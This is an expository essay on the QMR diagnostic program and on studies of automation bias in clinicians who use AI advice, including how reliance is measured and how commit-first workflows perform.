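QMR grew out of Miller's monthly chore of printing the INTERNIST-I knowledge base, which ran to several hundred pages, so that Myers could consult it. When the IBM personal computer appeared, Miller wrote programs that let Myers display and sort the material on a screen. More powerful machines then allowed Miller to add diagnostic functions, and Masarie became an equal partner in writing the code in 1985 and 1986. Instead of one long consultation, QMR offered a set of tools that each took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

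Miller describes three levels of help. At the lowest level, QMR was an electronic textbook that could be searched from several directions. A doctor could ask for the most common findings in porphyria, the findings that best confirm a suspicion of lupus, the diseases that predispose to a heart attack, or the diseases that most resemble acute gout. The first of these is easy to look up in a printed textbook and the last is hard, because the chapters list findings by disease, while a doctor usually has to work from findings to disease.

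The middle level combined entries from the knowledge base. Its main tool was the relationships function. The doctor chose up to ten findings that seemed central to the case, and QMR searched for diseases that could account for all of them. An answer could be a single disease or a group of two to four related ones, such as a disease that predisposes to a second and causes a third.

Miller's example uses four findings: fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen, and a low proportion of red cells in the blood. QMR returned 135 ranked possibilities. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, a slow infection of the lining of the heart, came first because it explains all four by itself. Acute lymphocytic leukaemia ranked lower, as did rheumatoid arthritis complicated by both Felty's syndrome, which enlarges the spleen, and the anaemia that often accompanies chronic disease. The relationships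 function could propose these linked conditions together, which partly supplied the unifying explanations that INTERNIST-I had missed.

The tool left the doctor to do two pieces of reasoning that INTERNIST-I had done itself, choosing which findings mattered and deciding what to do with 135 possibilities. Choosing a few pivotal findings is a good way to simplify a hard case, and Eddy and Clanton had found in 1982 that expert discussants of published cases did this. It can also mislead. If the murmur was harmless and had been there since childhood, there would be less reason to rank endocarditis first, but the doctor could not learn this from the function.

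QMR could also assess a diagnosis that the user proposed, which INTERNIST-I had never allowed. The doctor entered the case and named a disease, and the program returned three ranked lists:

- findings that the patient had and the disease explained
- findings that the disease would lead one to expect but that the patient did not have
- findings not yet mentioned that would be good next steps towards confirming the disease

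For the patient whom INTERNIST-I scored for alcoholic hepatitis in the previous section, the first list would include the jaundice, the enlarged liver and the Mallory bodies. Loss of appetite would go on the second, because the disease usually causes it and this patient was eating normally. Recent drinking might well appear on the third, because it is common in the disease and nobody had mentioned it. INTERNIST-I had deducted 15 points for the good appetite without showing the doctor, whereas QMR showed the mismatch to the doctor, who could decide that a biopsy mattered more.

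As Miller describes them, none of the lists showed the patient's findings that the proposed disease could not explain. INTERNIST-I had subtracted points for those findings, which are often the best reason to doubt a favourite diagnosis. The third list suggested how to confirm the doctor's idea but not how to refute it, so a doctor who started with the wrong disease in mind could come away with a plan for pursuing it further. The second list offered some protection against this, but only to a doctor prepared to take it seriously.

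At this level, QMR could also work from a known disease. Given diabetes, for instance, it would list findings that might reveal complications, such as protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage. Another tool, a simulator, generated imaginary patients for students to diagnose.

The top level was a consultant like INTERNIST-I. Miller and Masarie had kept the oracle but reduced it to one tool among several. The program still used the same disease profiles and very similar scoring methods. If user control made a difference, it did so without much change in the quality of the program's reasoning.

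### The programs with and without their users

Miller concluded that tests should measure whether the same clinician does better with the program than without it, which cannot be determined by running the program on cases alone. He also distinguished "in vitro" studies, which use artificial cases or settings, from "in vivo" studies, in which clinicians use the program while caring for patients. A program should pass in vitro studies before anyone risks an in vivo study.

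The most prominent study of the period, *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994), tested the programs alone. Berner, Webster and colleagues entered the findings from 105 difficult real cases into QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in a program's list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. Experts considered only 19% to 37% of the listed diagnoses relevant, but on average each program suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of.

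A program that omits the right answer in 29% or more of hard cases is too unreliable to serve as an oracle. It may still help as an assistant, since two good additional ideas per case could be worth having, provided that the user can pick them out from a list in which most entries are irrelevant. Miller's chapter defends the study's methods but stresses its limits. To make the comparison fair, Berner and colleagues fixed the findings in advance and judged only the first list each program produced, although all four programs could have asked further questions. No doctor in the study used any of the programs to solve a problem of their own.

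Friedman, Elstein and colleagues tested the programs with users in *Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (1999). At three academic centres, 216 medical students, residents and faculty physicians each worked through nine difficult written cases, first alone and then with either QMR or Iliad. Their own lists of diagnoses included the correct one in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and in 45.4% afterwards. Students improved more than residents or faculty.

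That modest improvement was the balance of gains and losses. In about 6% of cases a participant gave up a correct diagnosis after wrong advice, so participants must have gained the right one in roughly 12%. The losses occurred even though participants had the control that Miller had asked for. They worked out each case on their own first, then chose what to enter and how to use the result. The study may also slightly overstate the programs' benefit, because everyone saw each case a second time when they turned to the computer, and a second look alone might have helped some of them.

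In *Effects of a Decision Support System on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance* (1999), Berner, Maisiak and colleagues had practising physicians use QMR on written cases that varied in difficulty and in how useful QMR's information was likely to be. The physicians did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR had better information to offer. The quality of the advice therefore mattered even though they were free to ignore it. A developer would hope for this result, but it also means that QMR helped physicians less when its information was poor, which may have been when they needed help.

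None of these three studies could test the complaint about wasted observation, because they all used written cases in which somebody else had examined the patient and decided what to record. A physician reading such a case has no first-hand knowledge of the patient to weigh against the program's advice, and so lacks the main advantage that Miller claimed for physicians.

### Why QMR disappeared

Masarie left the university in 1990 to found a company that sold QMR. The commercial version was at first identical to Miller's research version, but the two developed separately after 1990. First Databank, a Hearst subsidiary, bought the company a year or two after Masarie left the university. QMR is no longer on sale. This is some reason to doubt that the oracle model kept doctors away from INTERNIST-I, because QMR was built on the opposite principle.

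Miller suspects that inadequate training was to blame. Before QMR went on sale, its developers gave free copies to doctors who signed up for a tutorial of three half-days at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. They found that newcomers expected functions the program lacked and didn't know about many it had. After a one-hour lecture and demonstration, even very capable doctors could not use it productively, then or later. They needed to work on problems they cared about with an experienced user beside them. Miller thinks First Databank's customers never got enough of this supervised practice.

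He has an interest in that explanation because it attributes the problem to how a company taught the program rather than to how he designed it. He received royalties from QMR, though he gave most of them to charity. But the explanation also amounts to an admission that user control takes skill. INTERNIST-I controlled the questioning, so its user needed to know little beyond its vocabulary. With QMR, the doctor had to know which of a dozen tools suited the problem. In 1989, Bankowitz, Miller and colleagues evaluated a consultation service in which a team used the program on behalf of the doctors treating the patient. Those doctors didn't have to learn the program, but they also no longer controlled it themselves.

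Alper (2006), in *Decision Support Systems, Part II*, tells the story differently. Philip Alper, a practising internist who had worked on QMR at First Databank, still considered it "a black box" that doctors found hard to use or entirely trust. He thought the developers had been carried away by the prospect of automating diagnosis when a plain reference tool would have served doctors better. In his own practice he wanted a quick way to check a hunch, one that would give him the main features of a disease, the competing diagnoses, cheap tests to rule things out, and then the best test to confirm what remained. He adds that QMR had all of these functions.

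A physician who had worked on the product and valued the tools meant to replace the oracle still thought of it as an oracle. The commercial version may have drifted, or the consultant at the top level may have overshadowed everything below it. Either way, Alper's account suggests that user control was never properly tested in the market, and commercial failure is weak evidence about design anyway. First Databank next had Alper help build FirstTox, a guide to poisonings that the team designed to fit smoothly into doctors' work. New management stopped that project too after reconsidering its market, and the company bought a business that sold standard hospital order sets.

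The kind of program that did succeed is stronger evidence against the critique. By 2002, Miller reported, the only diagnostic programs in widespread use were small ones that interpreted electrocardiograms, blood gases and lung function tests. These are small-scale oracles, since the machine takes the measurements and prints an interpretation without the doctor steering it or asking it anything. Doctors accepted them anyway, presumably because the interpretation arrived with the test result and took no effort to get. If so, Miller and Masarie were probably wrong to put much of the blame for poor acceptance on the oracle model itself, and the hour of typing mattered more.

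Miller's later work points in that direction. At Vanderbilt University he helped develop WizOrder, an order-entry system that showed clinicians relevant information and warnings as they typed. In 2002 it was in use on 625 of the hospital's 650 beds. Because clinicians had to enter orders anyway, they saw the advice without first having to decide that they needed it.

Advice of this kind can reach a doctor who has not noticed a problem, which QMR could not do. Miller cites a 1976 trial by McDonald in which nine physicians received computer suggestions about conditions that they were treating with drugs or that the drugs might have caused. They acted on 51% of 327 events with a suggestion and 22% of 385 events without one. McDonald attributed many of the lapses to human limits in processing data rather than to any correctable failing. The physicians were able to respond, since they acted more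 than twice as often when the computer pointed out the event.

QMR's failure is therefore evidence mainly against programs that are separate from a doctor's usual work and have to be consulted. It is little evidence about whether doctors who stay in control reason better, because sales depend on convenience. Friedman's participants provide better evidence on that point. They were in control and still replaced some right answers with wrong ones, although they more often replaced wrong answers with right ones.

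## How wrong advice overrides a clinician's judgement, and how this is measured

Friedman and colleagues could count the correct diagnoses that participants gave up after wrong advice, but could not observe why. Experiments like theirs record the answers before and after the advice, so researchers have to infer the thinking in between, mostly from theories of attention and judgement.

### From a reliable system to a wrong diagnosis

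Suppose the doctor in the emergency department has used the LLM for six months and it has nearly always been right. Checking it has rarely changed what he did, so he attends to other things. According to the attention-based account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, he may even read the scribe's whole note without noticing that the duration is wrong. The review found the same tendencies in experts and novices, and practice alone did not remove them. Shifting his attention is also fairly sensible, since most of the checks he skips would have found nothing.

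The advice then becomes his starting point. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first information one receives. After reading "Crohn's disease" at the top of the list, the doctor asks whether there is enough reason to choose another diagnosis, when he might otherwise have asked what explains the pain. A diagnosis he had already settled on could anchor him too, which is partly why some workflows make clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

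Accepting the advice takes no time, while checking it means going back to the patient, repeating the questions and perhaps waiting for a scan. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists that also reviews earlier research, reports that automation bias also appears in people who have only one task to do, and that one possible explanation is the difficulty of verifying automated output. LLMs have probably increased the difference in time between accepting advice and checking it, because they produce in seconds a page of reasoning that takes much longer to check.

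Finally, the doctor reinterprets whatever does not fit. The patient said that her pain began at her navel, but he reasons that people are vague about where pain starts and that Crohn's disease can cause pain there too. Each thought is reasonable by itself. He may also ask about diarrhoea and weight loss, which bear on Crohn's disease, and never ask the questions that would point back to the appendix. The advice then influences which evidence he collects as well as how he interprets it.

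### Measuring reliance

An experimenter needs to know what a doctor thought before seeing advice to tell whether the advice overrode the doctor's judgement. Many studies report only how often people ended up agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that these figures don't separate reliance from coincidence. A doctor who had already thought of appendicitis before seeing it at the top of the LLM's list may not have relied on the LLM. Similarly, wrong advice has not misled a doctor who would have missed the cancer without it.

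Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer, see the advice and answer again. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the adviser could have helped, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those in which it could have done harm:

RAIR = cases where the clinician switched to the right advice ÷ all cases where the clinician was first wrong and the adviser right

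RSR = cases where the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was first right and the adviser wrong

Imagine two doctors, Ahmed and Brown, who each diagnose the same 100 patients. Before seeing any advice, both are right about the same 70. The adviser is right about 85.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Ahmed finally right | Brown finally right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
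| Wrong | Right | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **83** | **83** |

Both doctors improve from 70 to 83, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would think the adviser had helped them equally. But Ahmed's RAIR is 80% (20 of 25) and his RSR only 30% (3 of 10), so he abandoned seven of the ten correct diagnoses that the adviser contradicted. Brown's RAIR is 60% and her RSR 80%. She kept most of her correct diagnoses, but rejected correct advice about ten patients whom she had misdiagnosed. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that research on AI-assisted decisions often conflates how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are.

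The two ratios also show whether a doctor can tell good advice from bad. When the adviser disagrees with him, Ahmed gives way 80% of the time if it is right and 70% if it is wrong, so he barely distinguishes between the two. Brown gives way 60% and 20% of the time. RAIR and RSR would add up to about 100% for someone who followed the advice at random. They add up to 110% for Ahmed and 140% for Brown. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates what people lose by following advice too often or too seldom from what they lose by failing to tell situations apart.

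A doctor who copied the adviser every time would have an RSR of zero but would be right about 85 patients, two more than Ahmed or Brown. Schemmer and colleagues accept that copying is the best policy when the adviser is better than the doctor and its errors can't be detected. The doctor's own judgement helps only when the adviser's errors have a pattern that a person can recognise. In this example, a doctor who recognised every error would be right about 95 patients, ten more than by copying. A low RSR is a sign that a doctor is missing some of that gain.

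Researchers use different names for the same events, which makes their papers hard to compare. When a doctor abandons a wrong answer to follow correct advice, different schemes call it "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

Medical studies have often used an older measure, the negative consultation, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt recommended it in their 2012 review, and Rosbach and colleagues report that the studies in that review, including Friedman's trial, found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates look low partly because researchers divide by all cases, including those the clinician had wrong before the advice. Ahmed's seven lost diagnoses are 7% of all his cases, but 70% of the cases he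 had first diagnosed correctly.

Lyell and Coiera reviewed the field again in 2017. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary of that review, the pooled evidence showed that faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who would have been wrong in 20 cases out of 100 would be wrong in about 25. The evidence came from tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs, and it predates LLMs.

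### Pathologists and an imperfect program

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. All the wrong advice was real output from the program, which was accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the others, some of which came from collections it had not been trained on.

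The estimates matter because a tumour sample needs about 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing to be reliable. If a pathologist overestimates this percentage, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the program, the experts switched to the program's side of the 25% line that decides the test. They corrected an error in 29 of these and gave up a right answer in 38, or 7% of all 560 estimates, which is the study's automation bias rate. The program still made the estimates more accurate on average, as their distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

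The 7% has the same weakness as the older figures, because the researchers divided by all 560 estimates and not just those in which an expert was first right and the program wrong. RSR would be more informative. Also, no group judged the images twice without the program. An expert who says 26% one week might say 24% a fortnight later with no prompting, so some of the 38 lost answers and some of the 29 corrections may be ordinary variation.

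For estimates on a scale, researchers can measure how far people move towards advice as well as whether they switch:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees the program's 20% and settles on 30% has moved halfway towards the program, which gives a weight of 0.5. Using a variant of this measure that always falls between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51, which they describe as moderate anchoring. But a sensible expert would also move halfway if the program's estimate were independent and about as good as their own. Experts still moved towards the program's estimate when it was worse than their first one. This is better evidence of bias, although they moved less far in those cases and had no sure way of knowing that the estimate was worse.

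Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each. Their errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the truth against 19.4 without it, but with 19 cases on each side and a lot of variation between them, this difference could easily be chance. Experts also moved further towards the program when time was short, 0.54 against 0.48. This finding about reliance is firmer because it uses nearly all the estimates.

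### Physicians and planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The training covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with conventional references. Half of the physicians received sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

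Three physicians, who did not know which group had written each answer, scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The group with sound advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the other group in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18 points.

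These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the flawed cases account for the whole difference, the physicians were about 37 percentage points less likely to put the right diagnosis first in those cases, and the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

It is harder to say how much of the gap was harm from wrong advice, because the trial had no group working without ChatGPT. Sound advice presumably helped the physicians who received it, so some of the gap may reflect that help, and only the rest would be correct judgement that wrong advice overrode. Separating the two would take a third group without ChatGPT, or an answer from every physician before they saw the advice.

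### Physicians and outcomes that contradict the label

Doctors often find out later how a patient did, so they might notice if an adviser is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. Half the patients were labelled, supposedly by an AI system, as highly sensitive to a new drug, and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically.

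In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, but their average rating was 70 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. In a real clinic, 44% of the patients with the less favourable label would have gone without a drug that worked.

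In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 physicians gave the drug to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second.

The label seems to have influenced the physicians partly by changing the outcomes they saw. On average they treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the other 30. At a 70% recovery rate, they would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and 8 in the second. Someone who counts recoveries after treatment without comparing them with recoveries among untreated patients will conclude that the drug works, and works better in the first group. Consistent with this, physicians who gave more doses to the patients labelled less sensitive also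 tended to rate the drug more highly for those patients.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable explanation. Doctors usually have good reason to trust a classification they are given, and because the disease was invented, they had no knowledge of their own to check it against. That would explain the dosing, but it is less convincing for the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In the second experiment, the label accounts for the 20-point gap between the groups, but it cannot fully explain the ratings, because a useless drug scored 47 even where the AI had predicted a poor response. The effect may not depend on AI, since the same researchers had found it in 2025 among members of the public, using labels that they did not attribute to AI.

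### From the laboratory to the ward

In all of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a good current adviser would be on ordinary cases. It was wrong in half of the cases for Qazi's second group, the pathology program made serious errors on about half of its images, and the labels in the work by Vinas and colleagues were worthless throughout. Total harm in practice should be lower because doctors will see fewer wrong answers, but they may be more likely to accept each one. If doctors pay less attention when a system usually works, they may check an adviser that fails once in 50 cases less carefully than one that fails every other time. RSR could therefore get worse as advisers improve, even while patients do better overall.

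No patient was at risk in any of these studies, so some participants may have been less careful than they would be at work. On the other hand, they were not at the end of a night shift, when fatigue could make clinicians less careful. As in the QMR studies, the diagnostic cases were written vignettes or isolated images, and Rosbach and colleagues left out the clinical background that a pathologist would normally have. The experiments may therefore overstate how often a doctor who has examined the patient would give way to wrong advice.

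### Who is more susceptible

Experience seems to reduce reliance on advice but not eliminate it. The more experienced pathologists moved less towards the program's estimates. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision support system disagreed. Yet the physicians in the two drug experiments, who averaged 13 and 11 years of practice, were misled by the labels much as the public had been. Perhaps experience protects people only when it is relevant to the task. A pathologist has seen thousands of tumours, but nobody had experience of a disease that Vinas and colleagues had invented. If so, wrong advice may mislead a senior doctor as easily as a junior one when the question lies outside their specialty.

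Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the program, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Those who were more confident while using the program relied on it more. Their agreement with the program may have raised their confidence, rather than the reverse, since agreeing with a second opinion makes most people feel surer. Confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when pathologists used the program. A hospital could not rely on doctors' confidence to identify the cases in which the program had misled them.

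Studies conflict on how workload affects reliance on automation. The attention theory predicts more reliance when other tasks compete for attention, and the pathologists did rely more on the program under time pressure. In studies outside medicine cited by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure increased dependence on automation in one (2008) and reduced it in another (2022). The results may differ partly because the experimenters meant different things by pressure. A ten-second countdown on one image leaves no time to check the program's advice, whereas a long list of waiting patients gives a doctor a reason not to check it. Complacency research mostly describes the second kind of pressure.

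Doctors' general attitudes to AI may matter less than one would expect. In their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues asked physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither affected how the physicians used the drug, so a doctor who is openly sceptical about AI could still be following the label.

### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance, or dismissing correct advice, can harm a patient as much as following wrong advice. An appendix may burst in either case. Under-reliance attracts less attention because the result looks like a misdiagnosis the doctor would have made anyway. An experiment that plants an error in every piece of advice cannot detect under-reliance.

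In Qazi's trial, physicians with sound recommendations available still put the wrong diagnosis first in nearly 10% of cases. Some had not consulted ChatGPT, and others may have read the right answer and preferred their own. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported that physicians with access to an LLM did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources alone, although the LLM scored higher than both groups on its own. The physicians may have rejected good answers, or their prompts may not have produced any.

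The pathologists, too, were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the program was right or wrong. Research on advice between people has found similar reluctance. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate, when about 50% would usually serve them better. They move further towards an algorithm's estimate. In one study, general practitioners estimating patients' cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI's figure.

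The experience and confidence that help a pathologist resist the program's errors will therefore probably also make them resist its corrections. Whether it is worse to accept wrong advice or reject right advice depends on how accurate the doctor is compared with the adviser. In the example of the 100 patients, good advice could correct a wrong diagnosis in 25 and bad advice could overturn a right one in 10, so a one-point gain in RAIR meant two and a half times as many additional correct diagnoses as a one-point gain in RSR. That ratio will grow as advisers improve.

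### Whether AI-literacy training helps

Wrong advice substantially lowered the scores of Qazi's physicians, even though they had had 20 hours of training on LLMs, including practice in critical evaluation. This fits with the 2010 review of complacency and bias, which concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, however, calls adequate training in the abilities and limits of LLMs "essential before clinical deployment".

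Qazi's result shows that such training is not enough. It cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone in the trial had received it, and untrained physicians might have done worse. A proper test would assign the training at random and measure both RAIR and RSR afterwards. Measuring RSR alone could make a bad course look good, since teaching doctors to distrust everything an LLM wrote would raise RSR but lose much of the benefit of using the LLM.

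Training can help doctors tell right answers from wrong ones only if the two differ in a way doctors can learn to spot. One possible sign is consistency, which a doctor can check by asking an LLM the same question several times. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested this with small models that are far weaker than the best available. On a set of medical examination questions, the system gave the same answer all eight times to 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. Repeating the question would not have exposed any of them. Confronting the system with evidence against its answer worked somewhat better. Across the tests, it abandoned between 14% and 27% of its unanimous wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Challenging an LLM is therefore probably a better habit to teach than asking it again, although most of the wrong answers survived the challenge.

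## Making the clinician reason before the advice appears

Training did not stop Qazi's physicians from following wrong advice, but a hospital can also change when the advice arrives. In a commit-first workflow, the clinician records a judgement before seeing the adviser's. The doctor in the emergency department would enter "appendicitis, possibly Crohn's disease" in the record before the software displayed its own list. Other sequences are possible, and they differ in how strongly they anchor the doctor, how long a case takes, and what information the doctor and the software have.

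If the advice comes first, the doctor reads the list of possible diagnoses before he meets the patient. This saves him some of the work of forming hypotheses, and the list may include a disease he would not have thought of, which he can then ask her about during the visit. But if the list includes Crohn's disease, he also takes the whole history with that disease in mind.

Advice can also appear alongside the evidence, for example as a label next to a scan. This is quick because the doctor weighs everything in one pass, but afterwards nobody, including the doctor, can tell what he would have concluded alone.

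Having the doctor commit to a judgement before seeing the advice prevents the advice from anchoring that first judgement. It also provides a record of the judgement, which is needed to calculate RAIR and RSR. But it adds work, because the doctor has to reopen a case he had finished, and he may anchor on his own answer instead. A useful suggestion about what to ask the patient may also reach him after she has left for her scan.

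The software can also withhold its advice until the doctor asks for it or a fixed time has passed. Advice on request adds no work in easy cases, but, as with QMR, doctors who have not noticed a problem will not receive it, and doctors who ask immediately have not reasoned first. A delay gives doctors time to form a view, but they may not use the time that way.

### What an independent answer is worth

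Suppose that a clinician working alone is wrong in 30% of cases and the adviser in 15%, the same rates as for Ahmed, Brown and their adviser in the previous section. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the clinician is no more likely to be wrong when the adviser is wrong than when it is right. In 100 cases, the adviser would be wrong in 15, and the clinician would be right in 70% of those, or 10.5 on average.

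| Per 100 cases | Adviser right | Adviser wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 59.5 | 10.5 | 70 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 25.5 | 4.5 | 30 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

A clinician who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the advice has all 10.5 of those right answers on record. If seeing wrong advice first turns half of them wrong, those 5.25 cases look like agreement between doctor and software, and nobody has a reason to investigate them. Agreement on a wrong answer can then rise to 9.75 cases per 100, compared with at most 4.5 when the two judge separately. A hospital that treated agreement as a double check would miss about twice as many errors as it expected.

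The 10.5 right answers that only the clinician gives help patients only if someone acts on them, and a disagreement does not show whom to believe. Of the 36 cases in which only one of the two is right, the adviser is right in 25.5, or 71%. Copying the adviser every time would again give 85 right answers, so the clinician has to settle more than 71% of these disagreements correctly to do better. If a scan, a second examination or a colleague's opinion settled 80% of them correctly, the total would be about 88. Committing first therefore helps mainly by identifying the patients who need another look. In this example, that is about a third of all patients, which would be a heavy load for a busy department.

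Real errors are correlated, so the benefit is smaller than this. Some patients are hard for anyone to diagnose, because their disease is at an early stage or looks like something else. Doctors and LLMs also learn from much of the same literature, which mostly describes typical cases. And they often work from the same note, so a scribe's mistake about how long the pain has lasted can mislead both.

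Suppose that 20 of the 100 cases are hard, and that the clinician is wrong in 80% of these and the adviser in 55%. In the other 80 cases, the clinician is wrong in 17.5% and the adviser in 5%. Their overall error rates are still 30% and 15%, but the clinician is now right in only 5.5 of the adviser's 15 failures. Nearly half of the benefit is lost, even though neither has seen the other's answer. Changing the order of work cannot restore it, but a doctor with information that the software lacks might, for example if the patient told the doctor that her pain had moved.

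### Radiologists who committed first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the commit-first order with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw an AI program's output alongside each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings before revealing the output, and could then change their answers.

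The program showed a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, so if radiologists reported findings much more often just above the threshold, the flag was probably the reason. Reporting rose at the threshold by an estimated 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the output from the start and 11 points among those who committed to a reading before seeing it, so committing first roughly halved the flag's influence.

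Committing first did not make the radiologists more accurate. Those who did so were right about 90% of findings and the others about 91%, while the program alone was right about 94%. The reason is clearest for the findings on which radiologists usually agree. When the program was wrong about one of these, accuracy was 66% for those who committed first and 62% for the others. When the program was right, accuracy was 94% for those who committed first and 96% for the others. Because the program was right far more often than it was wrong, the small loss when it was right cancelled the larger gain when it was wrong. With so few radiologists, differences of this size could also be due to chance.

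The radiologists who committed first revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the program had disagreed. They were also less inclined than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the program. They seem to have treated their first answer as final, which is a problem because the value of the commit-first order depends on someone taking a second look at disagreements.

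How recently someone committed to an answer may matter. Rosbach's pathologists, who had given their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, moved about halfway towards the program's figure, perhaps because they had no fresh answer to defend. This is only a guess, since the two studies used different tasks and measures.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected the extra step to slow people down. The radiologists who committed to an answer first rated the program as less useful, which is unsurprising given how little they used it. The program offered only a flag and a percentage, and they might have used it more if it had given reasons.

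### A trial of first and second opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders using software that did give reasons. The participants were 70 American physicians, 39 of them still in training and nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on a 19-point scale.

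The software was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In the first-opinion group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the software's analysis before writing their own. In the second-opinion group, 43 physicians first answered with conventional resources such as UpToDate or Google, then pasted in both the case and their answers. The software was instructed to analyse the case independently, then produce a table comparing the two analyses, with a critique of each diagnosis. The first-opinion group could ask for this table too. Everyone could question the software before submitting a final answer.

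| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% | – |
| Software as second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Software as first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Software alone | 87% | – |

Physicians scored higher with either order than with conventional resources alone. However, their 75% baseline came from the second-opinion group's first answers, so some of that group's improvement may be due to looking at each case twice, as in Friedman's trial of QMR.

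The trial did not establish which order is better. The first-opinion group scored 3 points higher than the second-opinion group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2 points lower to 8 points higher. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher. This was a secondary result and imprecise, with an interval from 1 to 16 points.

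Physicians who saw the advice first could have scored well even if they anchored strongly on it. The software scored higher than unaided physicians, so moving towards its answers would usually have raised their scores. The trial was not designed to test what happened when the software was wrong, which is the important question for safety. The researchers planted no errors, and there was no record of what the first-opinion group would have thought without the software. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 after the physicians saw the software's analysis, so even physicians who had committed to an answer sometimes replaced it with a worse one.

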